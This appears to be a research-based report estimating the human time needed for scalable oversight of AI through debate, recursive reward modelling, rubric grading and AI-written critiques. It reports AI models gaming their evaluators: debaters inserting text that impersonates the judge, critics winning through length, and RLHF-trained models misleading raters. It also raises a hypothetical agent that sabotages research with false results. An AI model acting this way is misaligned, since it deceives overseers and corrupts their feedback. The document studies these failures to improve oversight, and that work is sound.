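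Other results help show where human time is worth spending. Judges who could question the debaters between rounds were no more accurate than judges who read a finished transcript, so a developer could leave out the questioning. Combining several judges' verdicts, with more weight on the confident ones, raised accuracy from 88% to between 95% and 98%. But six verdicts take 54 minutes, more than twice as long as reading the story. Keeping only verdicts with at least 75% confidence raised accuracy to 94% but left 35% of the questions for someone else to settle.

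The judges also needed preparation. Khan and colleagues hired 30 people at $35 an hour and had each judge 24 questions for practice and 24 more as a test. They kept 21, based on how often each person agreed with the others and how well each explained their verdicts. At nine minutes per verdict, the 1,440 practice and test verdicts took about 216 hours, compared with about 143 hours for the 953 verdicts in the final experiment. The 21 judges then spent another hour or two each learning to state their confidence accurately. These costs would be small for a company that collected a million verdicts, but it would have to pay some of them again for each new subject.

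In both experiments, the debaters had a text that the judge couldn't see. When Khan and colleagues tried questions without a hidden text, using models as judges, debate generally didn't help. Real oversight may look more like this, with a judge who can see all the evidence but lacks the skill or time to make sense of it.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested people under these harder conditions. They recruited members of the public online and asked them about little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror images of ordinary biological molecules). About half started with a mistaken belief about the topic. Every participant read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, in which each side had three turns of about 100 words.

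Accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% afterwards. With a single adviser, it went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. People seem to correct themselves when they hear both sides, even without a hidden text. But 57.6% is not much better than a coin toss, and a developer who trained on such verdicts would reward the wrong debater in more than two out of five cases.

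Groups did better only when they voted. Votes weighted by confidence were right 65.3% of the time after the debate, compared with 45.8% before. Letting groups of two to four people discuss the debate for three to ten minutes barely changed individual accuracy, which was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after. With four people and a coordinator, a ten-minute discussion uses 50 minutes of human time, so a developer would do better to spend that time on more verdicts.

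### When a model replaces the human judge

Most of the savings in human labour from debate in training would come from using a model as judge. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, averaged eight verdicts per debate from a model judge. Across 300,000 debates, that would be 2.4 million verdicts. People taking nine minutes per verdict would need 360,000 hours, or 180 working years.

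Michael and colleagues describe a process in which people first judge debates on many subjects, and developers use their verdicts to train a model judge, much as they would train a reward model. People keep judging new debates as the debaters improve and the subjects change. Since judges must not know the answers beforehand, someone has to keep finding unfamiliar questions, which gets harder as the judges learn more about a subject. Human work therefore moves from judging every debate to preparing questions and correcting the model judge.

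Model judges have often been worse than people. In the 2024 experiment by Khan and colleagues, the best model judge was right 76% of the time, compared with 88% for people. Models favoured longer arguments, and some changed their verdict when the two answers swapped places. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), Zachary Kenton and others at Google DeepMind tested weak model judges on a wide range of tasks. When the debaters had no hidden information, holding a debate didn't reliably beat asking the judge to answer without one.

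Debate has mixed effects on the accuracy of newer model judges. In the experiments by Carro and colleagues, it raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though this may have been chance. The accuracy of Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) tested model judges on tasks with checkable answers and, according to Carro and colleagues, found that debate helps only when the debaters are better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. A developer would have to test a judge to know whether debate helps it.

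Debaters also learn during training to exploit the judge's weaknesses, which researchers call reward hacking. Kenton and colleagues trained a model on competition-style mathematics, with a weaker model as judge. When the judge saw only the solution, the trained model learned to add comments pretending to be the judge. Less than a third of the way through training, about 90% of its answers contained such comments. The judge's written evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500, and the judge accepted more and more wrong answers.

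The judge was much more reliable when a second copy of the model criticised each solution. The trained model's best accuracy was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when an answer key replaced the judge. But the critic also exploited the judge. In early tests, it won almost every debate by writing at length, until the researchers limited how much it could write. They think debate training will lead to such exploitation unless developers restrict the players. People also have to find suitable restrictions by trial and error.

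Kenton and colleagues could tell when the judge failed because every problem had a known answer. They used these answers to measure accuracy but not to train with debate. Debate matters most for tasks without known answers, such as open-ended research, where people would have to check the judge's verdicts themselves. If the judge is right about 85% of the time, they would need to check about 540 verdicts to estimate its accuracy to within three percentage points. At nine minutes each, that would take roughly 80 hours.

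Checking the judge model once before training isn't enough. The judge in this experiment never changed, but its verdicts got worse because the model it was judging learned to fool it. Ten checks during training would take about 800 hours, a small fraction of the time needed to judge every debate, but the people checking make mistakes too. If they are wrong 12% of the time, as the human judges were in the experiment by Khan and colleagues, a disagreement with the judge model doesn't show who is right.

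*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl and colleagues, 2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, examines what would justify relying on debate. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The paper's example is an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for example by reporting false results. The developer would have to show that the agent has become good at debate, that this skill makes it mostly honest, that it stays honest in use, and that the company can tolerate the remaining errors.

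Debate leads to honesty only if people answer the final questions correctly often enough and their mistakes don't follow a pattern that a debater can learn. If judges tend to believe confident claims about statistics, for example, training will produce debaters that make them. More verdicts from the same kind of judge won't fix this. Carro and colleagues cite theoretical work suggesting that juries of people with different backgrounds might, because their mistakes are less likely to coincide. With a jury of five, a verdict that takes one person nine minutes would take 45 minutes of human work.

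The sketch also relies on continued training to keep the agent honest after the company starts using it. People would have to keep supplying judgements, or checking the model that supplies them, for as long as the agent is in use.

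## Recursive reward modelling and the work of preparing feedback

In debate, people judge an argument about a piece of work. In recursive reward modelling, they judge the work itself, with help from AI assistants that they have trained on easier tasks. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, proposed the method for tasks that are too long, too technical or too unfamiliar for people to evaluate alone. It works as follows:

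1. People judge outputs on a fairly simple task, and developers use the judgements to train a reward model and then an AI agent, as they do for chatbots.
2. The agent helps people judge outputs on a harder task, for instance by summarising long material or checking one aspect of it.
3. These assisted judgements train a new reward model and a new agent, and the cycle repeats.

One example of recursive reward modelling is an agent that writes fantasy novels. Reading every novel would take far too long, so AI assistants summarise the plot, check the grammar and describe how the characters develop. Most educated people could do these jobs themselves, so they can also judge whether an assistant has done them well.

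Leike and colleagues compare the levels of recursion to statements in logic. In ordinary reward modelling, an agent claims that a plan works, and a person checks the plan. With one level of recursion, the agent claims that the plan survives every objection. An assistant looks for the best objection, and the person must judge the objection as well as the plan.

"Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling" predicts that the user's share of the evaluation will shrink as more levels are added. The total human hours can still be large, because every assistant needs its own training and checks. The table adds up these hours for the novel-writing agent, using made-up figures in which a user takes eight hours to read and rate a novel alone, or half an hour with three assistants.

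| Human work | Amount | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Decide what each assistant should cover | once | 100 |
| Label outputs to train the assistants | 15,000 labels at 6 minutes | 1,500 |
| Check assistants' answers against the novels | 300 checks at 1 hour | 300 |
| Rate novels with the assistants' help | 2,000 ratings at 30 minutes | 1,000 |
| Check ratings by reading novels in full | 50 novels at 8 hours | 400 |
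| Total | | 3,300 |

Without assistants, 2,000 ratings would take 16,000 hours, so the method saves about four-fifths of the work. People spend less than a third of the remaining time rating novels and the other 2,300 hours on preparation and checks, so the method saves time only if they have more than about 300 novels to rate.

Choosing what to cover matters more than one might expect from the 100 hours it takes, because if no assistant checks for plagiarism, the agent can copy freely without losing reward. Leike and colleagues suggest that one agent could propose how to divide the evaluation while another points out what the proposal omits.

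### How errors pass upward

Suppose the plot assistant's summaries tend to leave out loose ends. People who read them give muddled novels high ratings, the reward model learns to do the same, and the agent learns to write muddled novels. If developers then use this agent to help judge other fiction, the fault carries over to the next level of evaluation.

Small error rates can build up quickly. If each level introduces errors into 5% of the judgements that were still right, and nothing corrects them, about 19% are wrong after four levels. Leike and colleagues leave open whether this happens in practice. Errors might instead shrink if several agents judge the same output, or if some agents look specifically for mistakes.

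To find out, people need a check at each level that doesn't rely on the assistants below it. These checks take longer at higher levels, because they require the work that the assistants are meant to save. In the example, a label for an assistant takes six minutes, a check against the novel takes an hour and a full reading takes eight hours. If the next task were to choose the best of 100 manuscripts, a single independent check would take 800 hours.

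Leike (2024) points out in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that developers can test evaluators against better experts only until there are no better experts left to hire. Developers could instead plant flaws in outputs and see whether the evaluators notice, although he says it is difficult to make planted flaws look natural.

### Summarising books without reading them

OpenAI tried a version of the method on novels. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) used GPT-3, which could take in only about 1,500 words at a time. A program cut each book into about 200 passages, and the model summarised each one. It then summarised those summaries in groups of ten to thirteen, and repeated this until it had one summary of the whole book.

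Labellers wrote some summaries themselves and compared pairs of the model's summaries. They judged each summary only against the text the model had been given, which was a passage from the book at the lowest level and a set of other summaries at higher levels.

Labellers took 2.5 minutes to read a passage, another four to write a summary of it, and 1.5 to compare two summaries. They usually made three comparisons per passage so that they had to read it only once. Over the whole project, a written summary or a set of three comparisons generally took ten to fifteen minutes.

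By contrast, a labeller needed more than twelve hours to read a whole book and another hour to summarise it. Wu and colleagues estimate that labellers could have summarised at most 2,000 books in the time spent on about 100,000 labels. At 13 hours per book, that is up to 26,000 hours, or 13 working years.

The difference is more than fiftyfold, but it compares a whole book with one small piece of a book. Each book produced roughly 220 summarising tasks. Labelling all of them at ten minutes each would take about 37 hours, much longer than reading the book takes. The method saves time only because the model can learn from a few pieces and apply what it learns to the rest. It could do so in this case, as a model trained on just the opening group of passages and their combined summary did about as well on whole books as one trained on tasks from every level.

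The summaries were much worse than human-written ones. Just over 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6 out of 7, and just over 15% scored 5. Many read like lists of events, and the model often confused characters. One summary of Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land* never mentioned that he had been president. In *Pride and Prejudice*, the model took a request to dance as a marriage proposal, because the passage it was summarising was ambiguous.

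Whole-book summaries also scored lower than summaries at any single level, as one would expect if errors build up. A labeller could give a high score to an accurate summary of inaccurate summaries. Labellers agreed with each other less often when the summaries they worked from made little sense, so the labels got worse at higher levels. Wu and colleagues considered letting labellers look things up in the original book, but this would have made their work harder, and the models of the time couldn't have used so much text.

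Having people read some of the books revealed how much quality had been lost. Two labellers read each of 40 recent bestsellers, wrote their own summaries and rated the model's. At 13 hours per person per book, this took more than 1,000 hours, or about 4% of the estimated labelling time. That seems a reasonable amount of time to spend finding out that good scores on the pieces didn't mean the full summaries were good.

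### Why labels go out of date

A reward model is reliable only for outputs similar to those that people labelled. Suppose people compare early drafts of research reports and prefer the few that cite sources. The reward model learns to score citations highly. After some training, every report has citations, but some are invented. The reward model's training data has no invented citations with low ratings, so it scores these reports highly until people label some of them.

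Leike and colleagues describe an experiment on Atari games in which researchers trained a reward model, froze it and used it to train a new agent without further human feedback. The agent's score according to the reward model kept rising, while its actual score in the game collapsed. When people keep giving feedback during training, they can correct such loopholes as the agent finds them. Leike and colleagues think timely feedback could be too expensive, so they would like agents to ask for it when unsure.

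Recursion is another reason to relabel. Whenever Wu and colleagues improved their model, it summarised the passages differently, which changed the tasks one level up. They worked on the lowest level first, partly to avoid wasting human time on summaries of bad summaries. This reduces relabelling but doesn't end it, and labelling for each new round adds to the preparation time.

New labels can also be less accurate than old ones, because training may make outputs harder to judge. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) found that training on a reward model built from human preferences raised hurried raters' error rate on questions about stories from 40.8% to 48.2%. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll) traced much of this to faults in the set-up. Most of each story had been cut off during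 training. When Chandna and colleagues restored the missing text and used a newer model, accuracy rose to 72% and the model no longer exploited the reward model. They didn't repeat the test with people.

Developers can instead train models to produce work that is easy to check. In an OpenAI experiment that Leike describes, people had 45 seconds to decide whether a solution to a school mathematics problem was right. When researchers trained a model only to be correct, people became worse at checking its solutions. When the researchers trained it to convince a smaller model that was learning to spot wrong answers, people became more accurate and faster. However, the model then solved far fewer problems than it could have.

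### Raters and their time limits

Wen and colleagues hired 35 freelancers from Upwork as raters, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students. The raters had three minutes to choose between two answers to a question about a story. The stories take about 15 minutes to read, so the raters had to rely on the model's argument and whatever they could find by skimming. They earned $3 for a right answer and $1.50 for a wrong one, which comes to $30 to $60 an hour without breaks.

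Another ten raters, all students of computer science or electronic engineering, had ten minutes to decide whether each program was correct. They received $9 if they were certain and right, and $1 if they were certain and wrong. After training, they spent slightly longer on each program (558 seconds instead of 540) and wrote slightly more tests, yet made more mistakes.

Wu and colleagues paid their labellers by the hour and gave them fairly extensive training. A second labeller often commented in detail on a finished task, and the first could reply. This training and discussion are also verification labour, and the ten to fifteen minutes per task may not include them. Crowdsourced feedback often involves much less care. Wen and colleagues describe much of it as coming from anonymous, untrained users who spend perhaps a minute on each judgement. Pay and deadlines at commercial labelling firms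 may be quite different from those in these research projects.

Some ratings carry little information no matter how long raters spend on them. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) found that identical content received ratings across the entire scale, and suggests that people may have no real preference about routine facts or standard greetings. Asking raters the same question twice would show which ratings to discard, but would double the time spent on those questions.

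### From labels to rubrics

A comparison records which output a person preferred but not why. Developers now often have people write down what a good output needs, so that a model can grade outputs. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, note that such grading is now used both to test models and to reward them during training.

People can write down their standards at different levels of detail. In constitutional AI, a method from Anthropic, developers write a list of general principles, and a model judges which of two outputs follows them better. One list can cover millions of outputs, but the model has to interpret the principles in each case. A reference answer is an expert's own solution to a single task, which a model can compare with other solutions. A rubric breaks the standard into separate criteria, usually with a weight for each.

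Shah, Hines and colleagues (2026), in *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation*, use rubrics to grade notes that an AI system writes about medical appointments. The score is

S = 100 × Σ wᵢsᵢ / Σ wᵢ

where wᵢ is the weight of a criterion and sᵢ, between 0 and 1, is how far the note meets it. Suppose a rubric gives 5 points for recording a new dose, 3 for the reason and 2 for leaving out what is already in the chart. A note that gets the dose right, gives half the reason and repeats old information scores 100 × (5 + 1.5) / 10 = 65%. A model decides each sᵢ, so once the rubric exists, nobody has to read the note.

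*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, reports that 262 physicians wrote 48,562 rubric criteria for the 5,000 conversations in HealthBench, a medical test for chatbots. It calls the cost of such work prohibitive and says this cost is the main reason for research into generating rubrics automatically.

Other projects have reported how many hours they took. *ResearchRubrics* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) took more than 2,800 hours to produce 101 research questions with 2,593 criteria, or nearly 28 hours per question and 65 minutes per criterion. One expert wrote each question and its rubric, a second discussed them with the first until both were satisfied, and a third reviewed them last. The experts had strong backgrounds in science or technology but weren't necessarily specialists in the subject.

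Twenty clinicians in the project by Shah and colleagues spent 919 hours on rubrics for 823 appointments. Each clinician picked the best and the worst of several AI-written notes and then wrote a rubric. A rubric passed if a model using it scored the best note above the worst in all three attempts. The clinicians produced 5,797 rubrics, of which 3,060 passed and 1,646 went into use. That is 18 minutes for each rubric that passed and 34 minutes for each one in use.

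Rubrics contain mistakes as well. For *OfficeTown* (2026), a test of AI agents on office work, 71 experts reviewed 32,274 criteria and made 3,842 recommendations to edit, remove, merge or split them, about one for every eight criteria. The final test included only 406 of the 1,051 candidate tasks. For *PRBench* (2025), which covers finance and law, experts wrote the criteria under several layers of quality control, and an independent expert still disagreed with about 6% of them.

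Models can help write rubrics. In *Xpertbench* (2026), an expert supplies a reference answer, a model drafts a rubric from it, and the expert revises the draft. At least one other expert then reviews the rubric, and senior experts spot-check about 30% of the tasks. Sharma and colleagues decided against AI drafts because people who only review a draft may be drawn towards what it already contains. Reviewers can overlook a missing criterion particularly easily, so AI drafts may save time partly by making the rubrics worse.

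Rubric writers can also reuse criteria. *FinProBench* (2026), a test for financial AI agents, uses a general rubric for each professional role and adapts it to individual tasks. Each task's rubric takes 60–70% of its criteria from the general one, which cuts the time to build it from about four hours to about 35 minutes. Writing the general rubric is additional work, and a criterion that suits most tasks may not suit all of them.

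### What model graders get wrong

A rubric saves human time only if a model can apply it properly. Rao and Callison-Burch tested five inexpensive graders on 5,003 decisions with existing human judgements. Three were language models and two were classifiers, which return only a probability for each permitted answer. Grading itself is now almost free. One of the classifiers, Jev, made all its decisions for about six cents.

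Accuracy is less impressive. On a HealthBench sample, the best language model agreed with the majority of human raters 79.6% of the time. With ten criteria per conversation, that would mean about two wrong verdicts per reply. An agent in training can also learn to exploit a grader's regular mistakes, as debaters do with a judge's.

The graders also made the same mistakes. On all seven datasets with graded scales, they agreed with one another more than with people. When Rao and Callison-Burch selected 84 errors that Jev had made with high confidence, the language models gave the same wrong answer 96% of the time, compared with about 50% if their errors had been independent. For the other classifier, the figures were 86.5% and 48%. The human raters had disagreed among themselves on most of Jev's confident errors, so some of these may be defensible verdicts, but the graders shared errors on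 clear cases too.

Shared errors limit what developers can gain by adding more graders. Combining several verdicts never reliably beat the best single grader. Having a classifier decide the easy cases and pass the doubtful ones to one of the language models improved accuracy by at most 2.7 percentage points, even with the cut-off chosen in hindsight. Larger language models repeated most of the same errors. Rao and Callison-Burch cite two 2025 studies with similar findings. One covered more than 350 models and found highly correlated errors across companies. The other found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable.

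Agreement between graders is therefore weak evidence that a verdict is right. Human checkers who look only at cases where the graders disagree will miss the errors the graders share. They also need to check some verdicts on which every grader is confident, even though these seem least worth their time.

Models can write rubrics too, at roughly a thousandth of the cost in the project by Shah and colleagues. For later versions of the note-writing system, model-written rubrics agreed with a clinician's about as well as two clinicians' rubrics agreed with each other, though neither agreed very well. The correlation between two clinicians' rankings was about 0.4 on a scale from −1 to 1, so their rubrics put about 70% of pairs of notes in the same order, compared with 50% by chance. The two levels of agreement converged partly because the notes improved, which left fewer clear differences for the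 clinicians to agree on. Shah and colleagues recommend using both kinds of rubric, with the clinicians' as the standard.

### When a rubric pays for itself

The usual reply to concerns about preparation time is that one rubric or set of labels can serve many outputs. The number of outputs needed to break even is the preparation time divided by the human time saved per output. The table gives this number for three rubric projects, using assumed times for judging an output by hand and assuming no human checks on the model grader.

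| Rubrics | Preparation per task | Assumed time to judge one output by hand | Outputs per task to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shah and colleagues | 67 minutes | 5 minutes | 14 |
| Sharma and colleagues | 28 hours | 1 hour | 28 |
| *FinProBench*, from scratch | 4 hours | 30 minutes | 8 |
| *FinProBench*, adapted | 35 minutes | 30 minutes | 2 |

Developers who compare many versions of a system easily exceed these numbers. Shah and colleagues tested seven versions, with ten notes per appointment from each, so the rubrics for each appointment covered 70 notes. At five minutes per note, judging all 57,610 notes by hand would have taken about 4,800 hours instead of 919. If a clinician also judged every tenth note by hand to check the grader, the break-even number would rise only from 14 to 15.

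A user who wants only one report, by contrast, has no reason to spend 28 hours on a rubric to avoid an hour of reading. The user could write a general rubric for all reports, but it couldn't include the facts that a good answer to this particular question needs. Shah and colleagues wrote separate rubrics for each appointment because what belongs in a note depends on the patient. The criteria that are easiest to reuse often leave most of the checking to someone else.

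A rubric also stops being useful once most outputs do well on it. The first four versions of the note-writing system had median scores of about 84%. The fifth, which used newer AI models, had a median of 95%, and at least a quarter of its notes got full marks. Those notes all have the same score, so to compare them clinicians would have to write harder criteria or go back to reading the notes. By then the rubrics had been used to score 40 notes per appointment, nearly three times the break-even number.

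In training, a rubric may serve hundreds of attempts at the same task, which spreads the preparation time even further. But the agent also has hundreds of chances to find what the grader overlooks. A developer who counts on this reuse has to budget for people to keep checking outputs and rewriting criteria, and each rewrite saves time overall only if it is used to grade enough attempts.

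## AI-written critiques and the work of checking them

A person who doubts a model grader's score has to judge the whole output again. A critique gives that person something specific to check. It names a fault, such as a wrong date or a security hole, and usually quotes the passage that contains it.

The reviewer has to decide whether each fault the model lists is real, and also search the output for faults the list leaves out. A hurried reviewer can easily skip that search, because the finished review would look the same if a careful search had found nothing more.

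### What false alarms cost

Suppose a model makes k criticisms of each output, a share q of them is correct, and a person needs t minutes to examine each criticism. The person then spends k·(1 − q)·t minutes per output on false alarms.

Suppose a reviewer can check a report in 30 minutes without help. A model lists eight possible faults, half of which are real, and each takes three minutes to examine. The reviewer spends 8 × 0.5 × 3 = 12 minutes on false alarms.

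| Work on one report | Minutes |
|---|---|
| Examine four real faults | 12 |
| Examine four false alarms | 12 |
| Search for faults that the list omits | 10 |
| Total with the critique | 34 |
| Total without it | 30 |

The critique would have saved eight minutes if every criticism had been correct, but with the false alarms it adds four minutes to the review. With the same four real faults, the reviewer still saves time if there are two false alarms but not if there are three, so about two-thirds of the criticisms have to be correct. This also assumes that the reviewer can search for omitted faults in ten minutes. If that search takes 18 minutes, the critique saves no time even without false alarms.

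The formula covers only the false alarms that a reviewer recognises. If the reviewer believes one in ten false alarms, and each of those leads to 40 minutes of needless repairs, the average report takes another 16 minutes.

### OpenAI's early experiments

*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) describes an early test at OpenAI in which paid labellers were asked to find as many faults as they could in short summaries. Each summary covered one aspect of a text, such as a story's setting, and the texts were roughly 1,500 to 2,900 words long. Some labellers also saw up to eight criticisms written by a model, which they could adopt with a click and then edit. Labellers had no time limit.

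An earlier round of the project compared different numbers of criticisms:

| Help | Minutes per summary | Faults reported per summary | Minutes per fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.27 | 0.74 | 8.5 |
| Four criticisms | 5.82 | 1.06 | 5.5 |
| Eight criticisms | 6.26 | 1.31 | 4.8 |

When given eight criticisms, labellers spent as long on each summary as they did without help, but reported 77% more faults. In the main experiment, the increase was about 50%. Labellers must have discarded most of the criticisms, since they saw up to eight and reported fewer than two faults. Dismissing a bad criticism was presumably quick because each summary was at most a paragraph long.

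People shown AI-written critiques might simply accept bad ones. To test this, Saunders and colleagues had labellers write misleading summaries, each with a deliberate flaw that was hard to spot. Other labellers found the flaw 45% of the time with the critiques and 27% without them. The summaries' writers judged 71% of the criticisms from assisted labellers to be valid, compared with 73% from unassisted ones. The critiques therefore led people to report more real flaws, but even with unlimited time, they still missed more than half of the planted ones.

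The experiment also suggests that a short list of flaws is weak evidence that an output is sound. By the researchers' measurements, the model could sometimes recognise a flawed summary but not name the flaw. Training the model took more than 15,000 human-written critiques of summaries and nearly 42,000 human judgements of whether a critique was helpful. At a minute each, the judgements alone would take about 700 hours.

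Two years later, OpenAI tried critiques on code. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4, to find bugs in short Python programs that ChatGPT had written. They compared it with contractors who had a median of five years' experience with Python. Contractors had planted subtle bugs in some of the programs.

CriticGPT caught substantially more of the planted bugs than contractors did. Contractors who started from its comments wrote more complete reviews than those who started with a blank page, and raters preferred the assisted reviews 60% of the time. Assisted reviews contained more invented bugs and trivial complaints than unassisted ones. Compared with CriticGPT's own reviews, they contained fewer of these errors but were no more complete. Contractors often deleted CriticGPT's comments and less often added new ones,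 so their main contribution was to remove false alarms.

McAleese and colleagues found that contractors wrote better reviews with CriticGPT's help, but did not measure whether it saved effort. Contractors took about 50 minutes to write a review, and the paper doesn't compare times with and without help.

Developers can adjust how many comments a critic such as CriticGPT makes. CriticGPT averaged four per program. Longer critiques identified more real bugs but also included more invented ones. In the formula, raising k tends to lower q. Suppose a critic makes four comments, three of them correct, and a version set to comment more makes eight, four of them correct. At three minutes per comment, the reviewer spends another 12 minutes to learn of one more fault. McAleese and colleagues don't know which balance is best for training.

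Some false alarms are also hard to recognise. In one example, CriticGPT objected to how a short encryption program imported its software library and to a missing security check. At least one of its comments was wrong, but a reviewer would need to know about encryption software to tell which.

CriticGPT was also useful for choosing which answers to recheck. The researchers ran it on ChatGPT training data that one person had already rated flawless. When it reported a problem, a second person reviewed the answer with the critique. In 24% of these cases, the second person agreed that the problem substantially lowered the rating. Without critiques, second raters gave similarly poor ratings only 6% of the time. Finding one such answer would therefore take about four reviews instead of 17, though three out of four reviews would still find nothing serious.

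On harder programs, an early AI critic made no significant difference to contractors' accuracy, because it couldn't find the bugs either. The contractors had 20 minutes to decide which of two solutions to a programming-contest problem was correct, and they couldn't run the code.

Preparing CriticGPT took a lot of human work. For several months, contractors planted bugs in programs, explained each one and checked that the latest version of the critic missed it at least once in three attempts. They then ranked critiques of the altered programs. CriticGPT's detection rates are out of date because current models are much better at code than GPT-4 was, but people still have to separate real faults from those a critic invents.

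### Showing evidence or verdicts

An AI assistant can show people its conclusion, its reasoning or only the evidence it found. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) tested which of these helps human raters most. Raters recruited online judged whether individual sentences written by the chatbot Gemini were accurate. An AI fact-checker searched the web, selected quotations, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict with a confidence level.

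The fact-checker judged 87.7% of the 1,918 sentences correctly, compared with 75.1% for a typical unaided rater. It did worse than people only where its confidence was low. The researchers therefore accepted its verdict on most sentences and focused on the 280 where its confidence was lowest.

On those 280 sentences, raters were right 69.3% of the time without help and 73.3% when they saw the search results and quotations. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict removed the benefit. When the AI was right, raters who saw everything except the AI's confidence level were right 86% of the time, up from 71% without help, but when it was wrong, they did worse than unassisted raters.

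Combining the AI's verdicts with majority votes from raters who saw the quotations raised accuracy on all 1,918 sentences from 87.7% to 91.3%, or about 70 more correct verdicts. Each of the 280 sentences received five or six ratings. At about 15 ratings an hour, the ratings took roughly 100 hours of human work, or about an hour and a half per additional correct verdict.

By a later round, raters had more practice, and typical unassisted accuracy on the full set had risen to 82.7%. Quotations no longer helped significantly, and showing the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence made raters less accurate. It is unclear whether any of the help saved time. Raters in the main comparison averaged about 14 ratings an hour, counting those with and without help together.

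*To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, that compared how long 162 people took to check facts an AI had extracted from popular science articles. About 30% of the facts were wrong. One group had the full article, another saw three passages that a search program had picked out, and the third saw an AI-written explanation.

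The passages and the explanations both made checking faster. People with the passages were about as accurate as people with the full article, while those with explanations missed more of the wrong answers. The overall difference in accuracy was not statistically significant. The researchers told the model to justify every answer, including the wrong ones, so most of its explanations were closer to advocacy than to criticism. The researchers think people may still need the whole article to check more complex answers.

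A shared critique may also make reviewers less independent. In a feasibility test in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), four people who read the same AI critique of a research paper rated the paper 5, 5, 5 and 6. The conference's original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. Four people are too few to rule out chance, but if shared critiques make ratings more similar, hiring a second reviewer who reads the same critique adds less independent judgment than it seems to.

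### When checking is no better than accepting

Most of these experiments compare people with AI help to people without it. *Confirmation bias* makes a stricter comparison, between the accuracy of people who try to check an AI's answers and the accuracy they would get by accepting all of them.

In the first of its two studies, 192 people recruited online each answered four two-choice questions, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. They guessed first, then discussed the question with GPT-3.5 and could change their minds. They spent about seven minutes per question. Half of them also read the model's arguments for both answers before the discussion. The researchers had chosen questions so that the model's own answer was right on three of the four.

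People were right 55% of the time before discussing the questions with the model and 71% afterwards. Accepting the model's answers would have given them 75%. They were right on 72 of the 192 questions that the model had answered wrongly, but got about 100 of the other 576 wrong. In about half of the 72 cases, they had caught the model contradicting itself or worked out the answer by questioning it in different ways. In 20 others, the model gave the right answer during the discussion.

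Reading arguments for both sides didn't significantly improve overall accuracy (73% with the arguments, 69% without), though it did seem to help when the model was wrong. A possible £6 bonus made no significant difference.

In the second study, people had more time and better pay. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers in the UK worked through 48 questions on similar topics. For each question, they saw an answer from GPT-4, which was right 75% of the time, and then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. Half of the freelancers also received a list of points to research, which GPT-4 wrote to help them check its answer.

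People with the list were right 73% of the time and people without it 74%. At 20 minutes per question, the freelancers did about 1,700 hours of research and were no more accurate than if they had accepted every answer. Ten other people, who did their own research without seeing any AI answer, were right 73% of the time. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, better than all 106 people in the main study, though two others scored under 60%.

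Their research also made participants more confident in the AI's answer, even when it was wrong. This is an example of confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes. The participants knew that the AI was usually right, and they read its answer before they started their research. A wrong answer often contains many correct statements. Someone who confirms that a legal answer describes a statute correctly may then trust its conclusion, even if it misapplies the statute to the case. A bonus of $15 per correct answer in the second part of the study didn't prevent this misplaced confidence.

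The list of research points may have failed partly because many of the points were poor. Experts thought only about 40% of them were likely to lead a non-expert in a useful direction. The rest wasted time, much as false alarms do.

*Confirmation bias* also re-examines a 2022 experiment in which Bowman and colleagues reported that people talking to a chatbot did better than either people or the chatbot alone. On factual questions, people who reached the right answer had sent an average of 4.5 messages, while those who reached a wrong one had sent 5.6. This suggests that many people answered the questions they knew and accepted the chatbot's answer to the rest. That works only while people know things the model doesn't. The evidence is indirect, though, since people may also have longer conversations about harder questions.

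The two studies tested simple forms of help with models that are now old, and every question had only two possible answers. *Confirmation bias* cautions that its results provide little evidence about scalable oversight in general. The studies do show that a fair test needs to include a group that just accepts the AI's answers. If checkers are no more accurate than that group, the hours they spend checking don't improve accuracy.

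### Reviewing default judgments

When people sued over a debt don't respond, the creditor can ask the court for an uncontested ruling, called a default judgment. Staff at the Los Angeles Superior Court review up to 30,000 such requests a year and spend an average of about four minutes on each, although the files run to about 55 pages. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) audited 188 requests that the court had granted and found that it should have denied 4% and awarded less in another 10%.

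They built an assistant that goes through seven legal requirements, such as whether the creditor sued before the deadline. For each one, it recommends a decision and quotes the relevant parts of the file, with links to the pages. To test it, they trained 66 law students for 80 minutes. The students then reviewed 12 cases each, with or without the assistant, and had up to ten minutes per case. If time ran out, the software marked the remaining requirements as satisfied.

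The comparison covers 204 case reviews in each group. The total of 408 is about half the 792 that 66 people reviewing 12 cases each would produce. The table gives averages, some of them calculated from the published differences.

| | Without assistant | With assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions on requirements | 88% | 94% |
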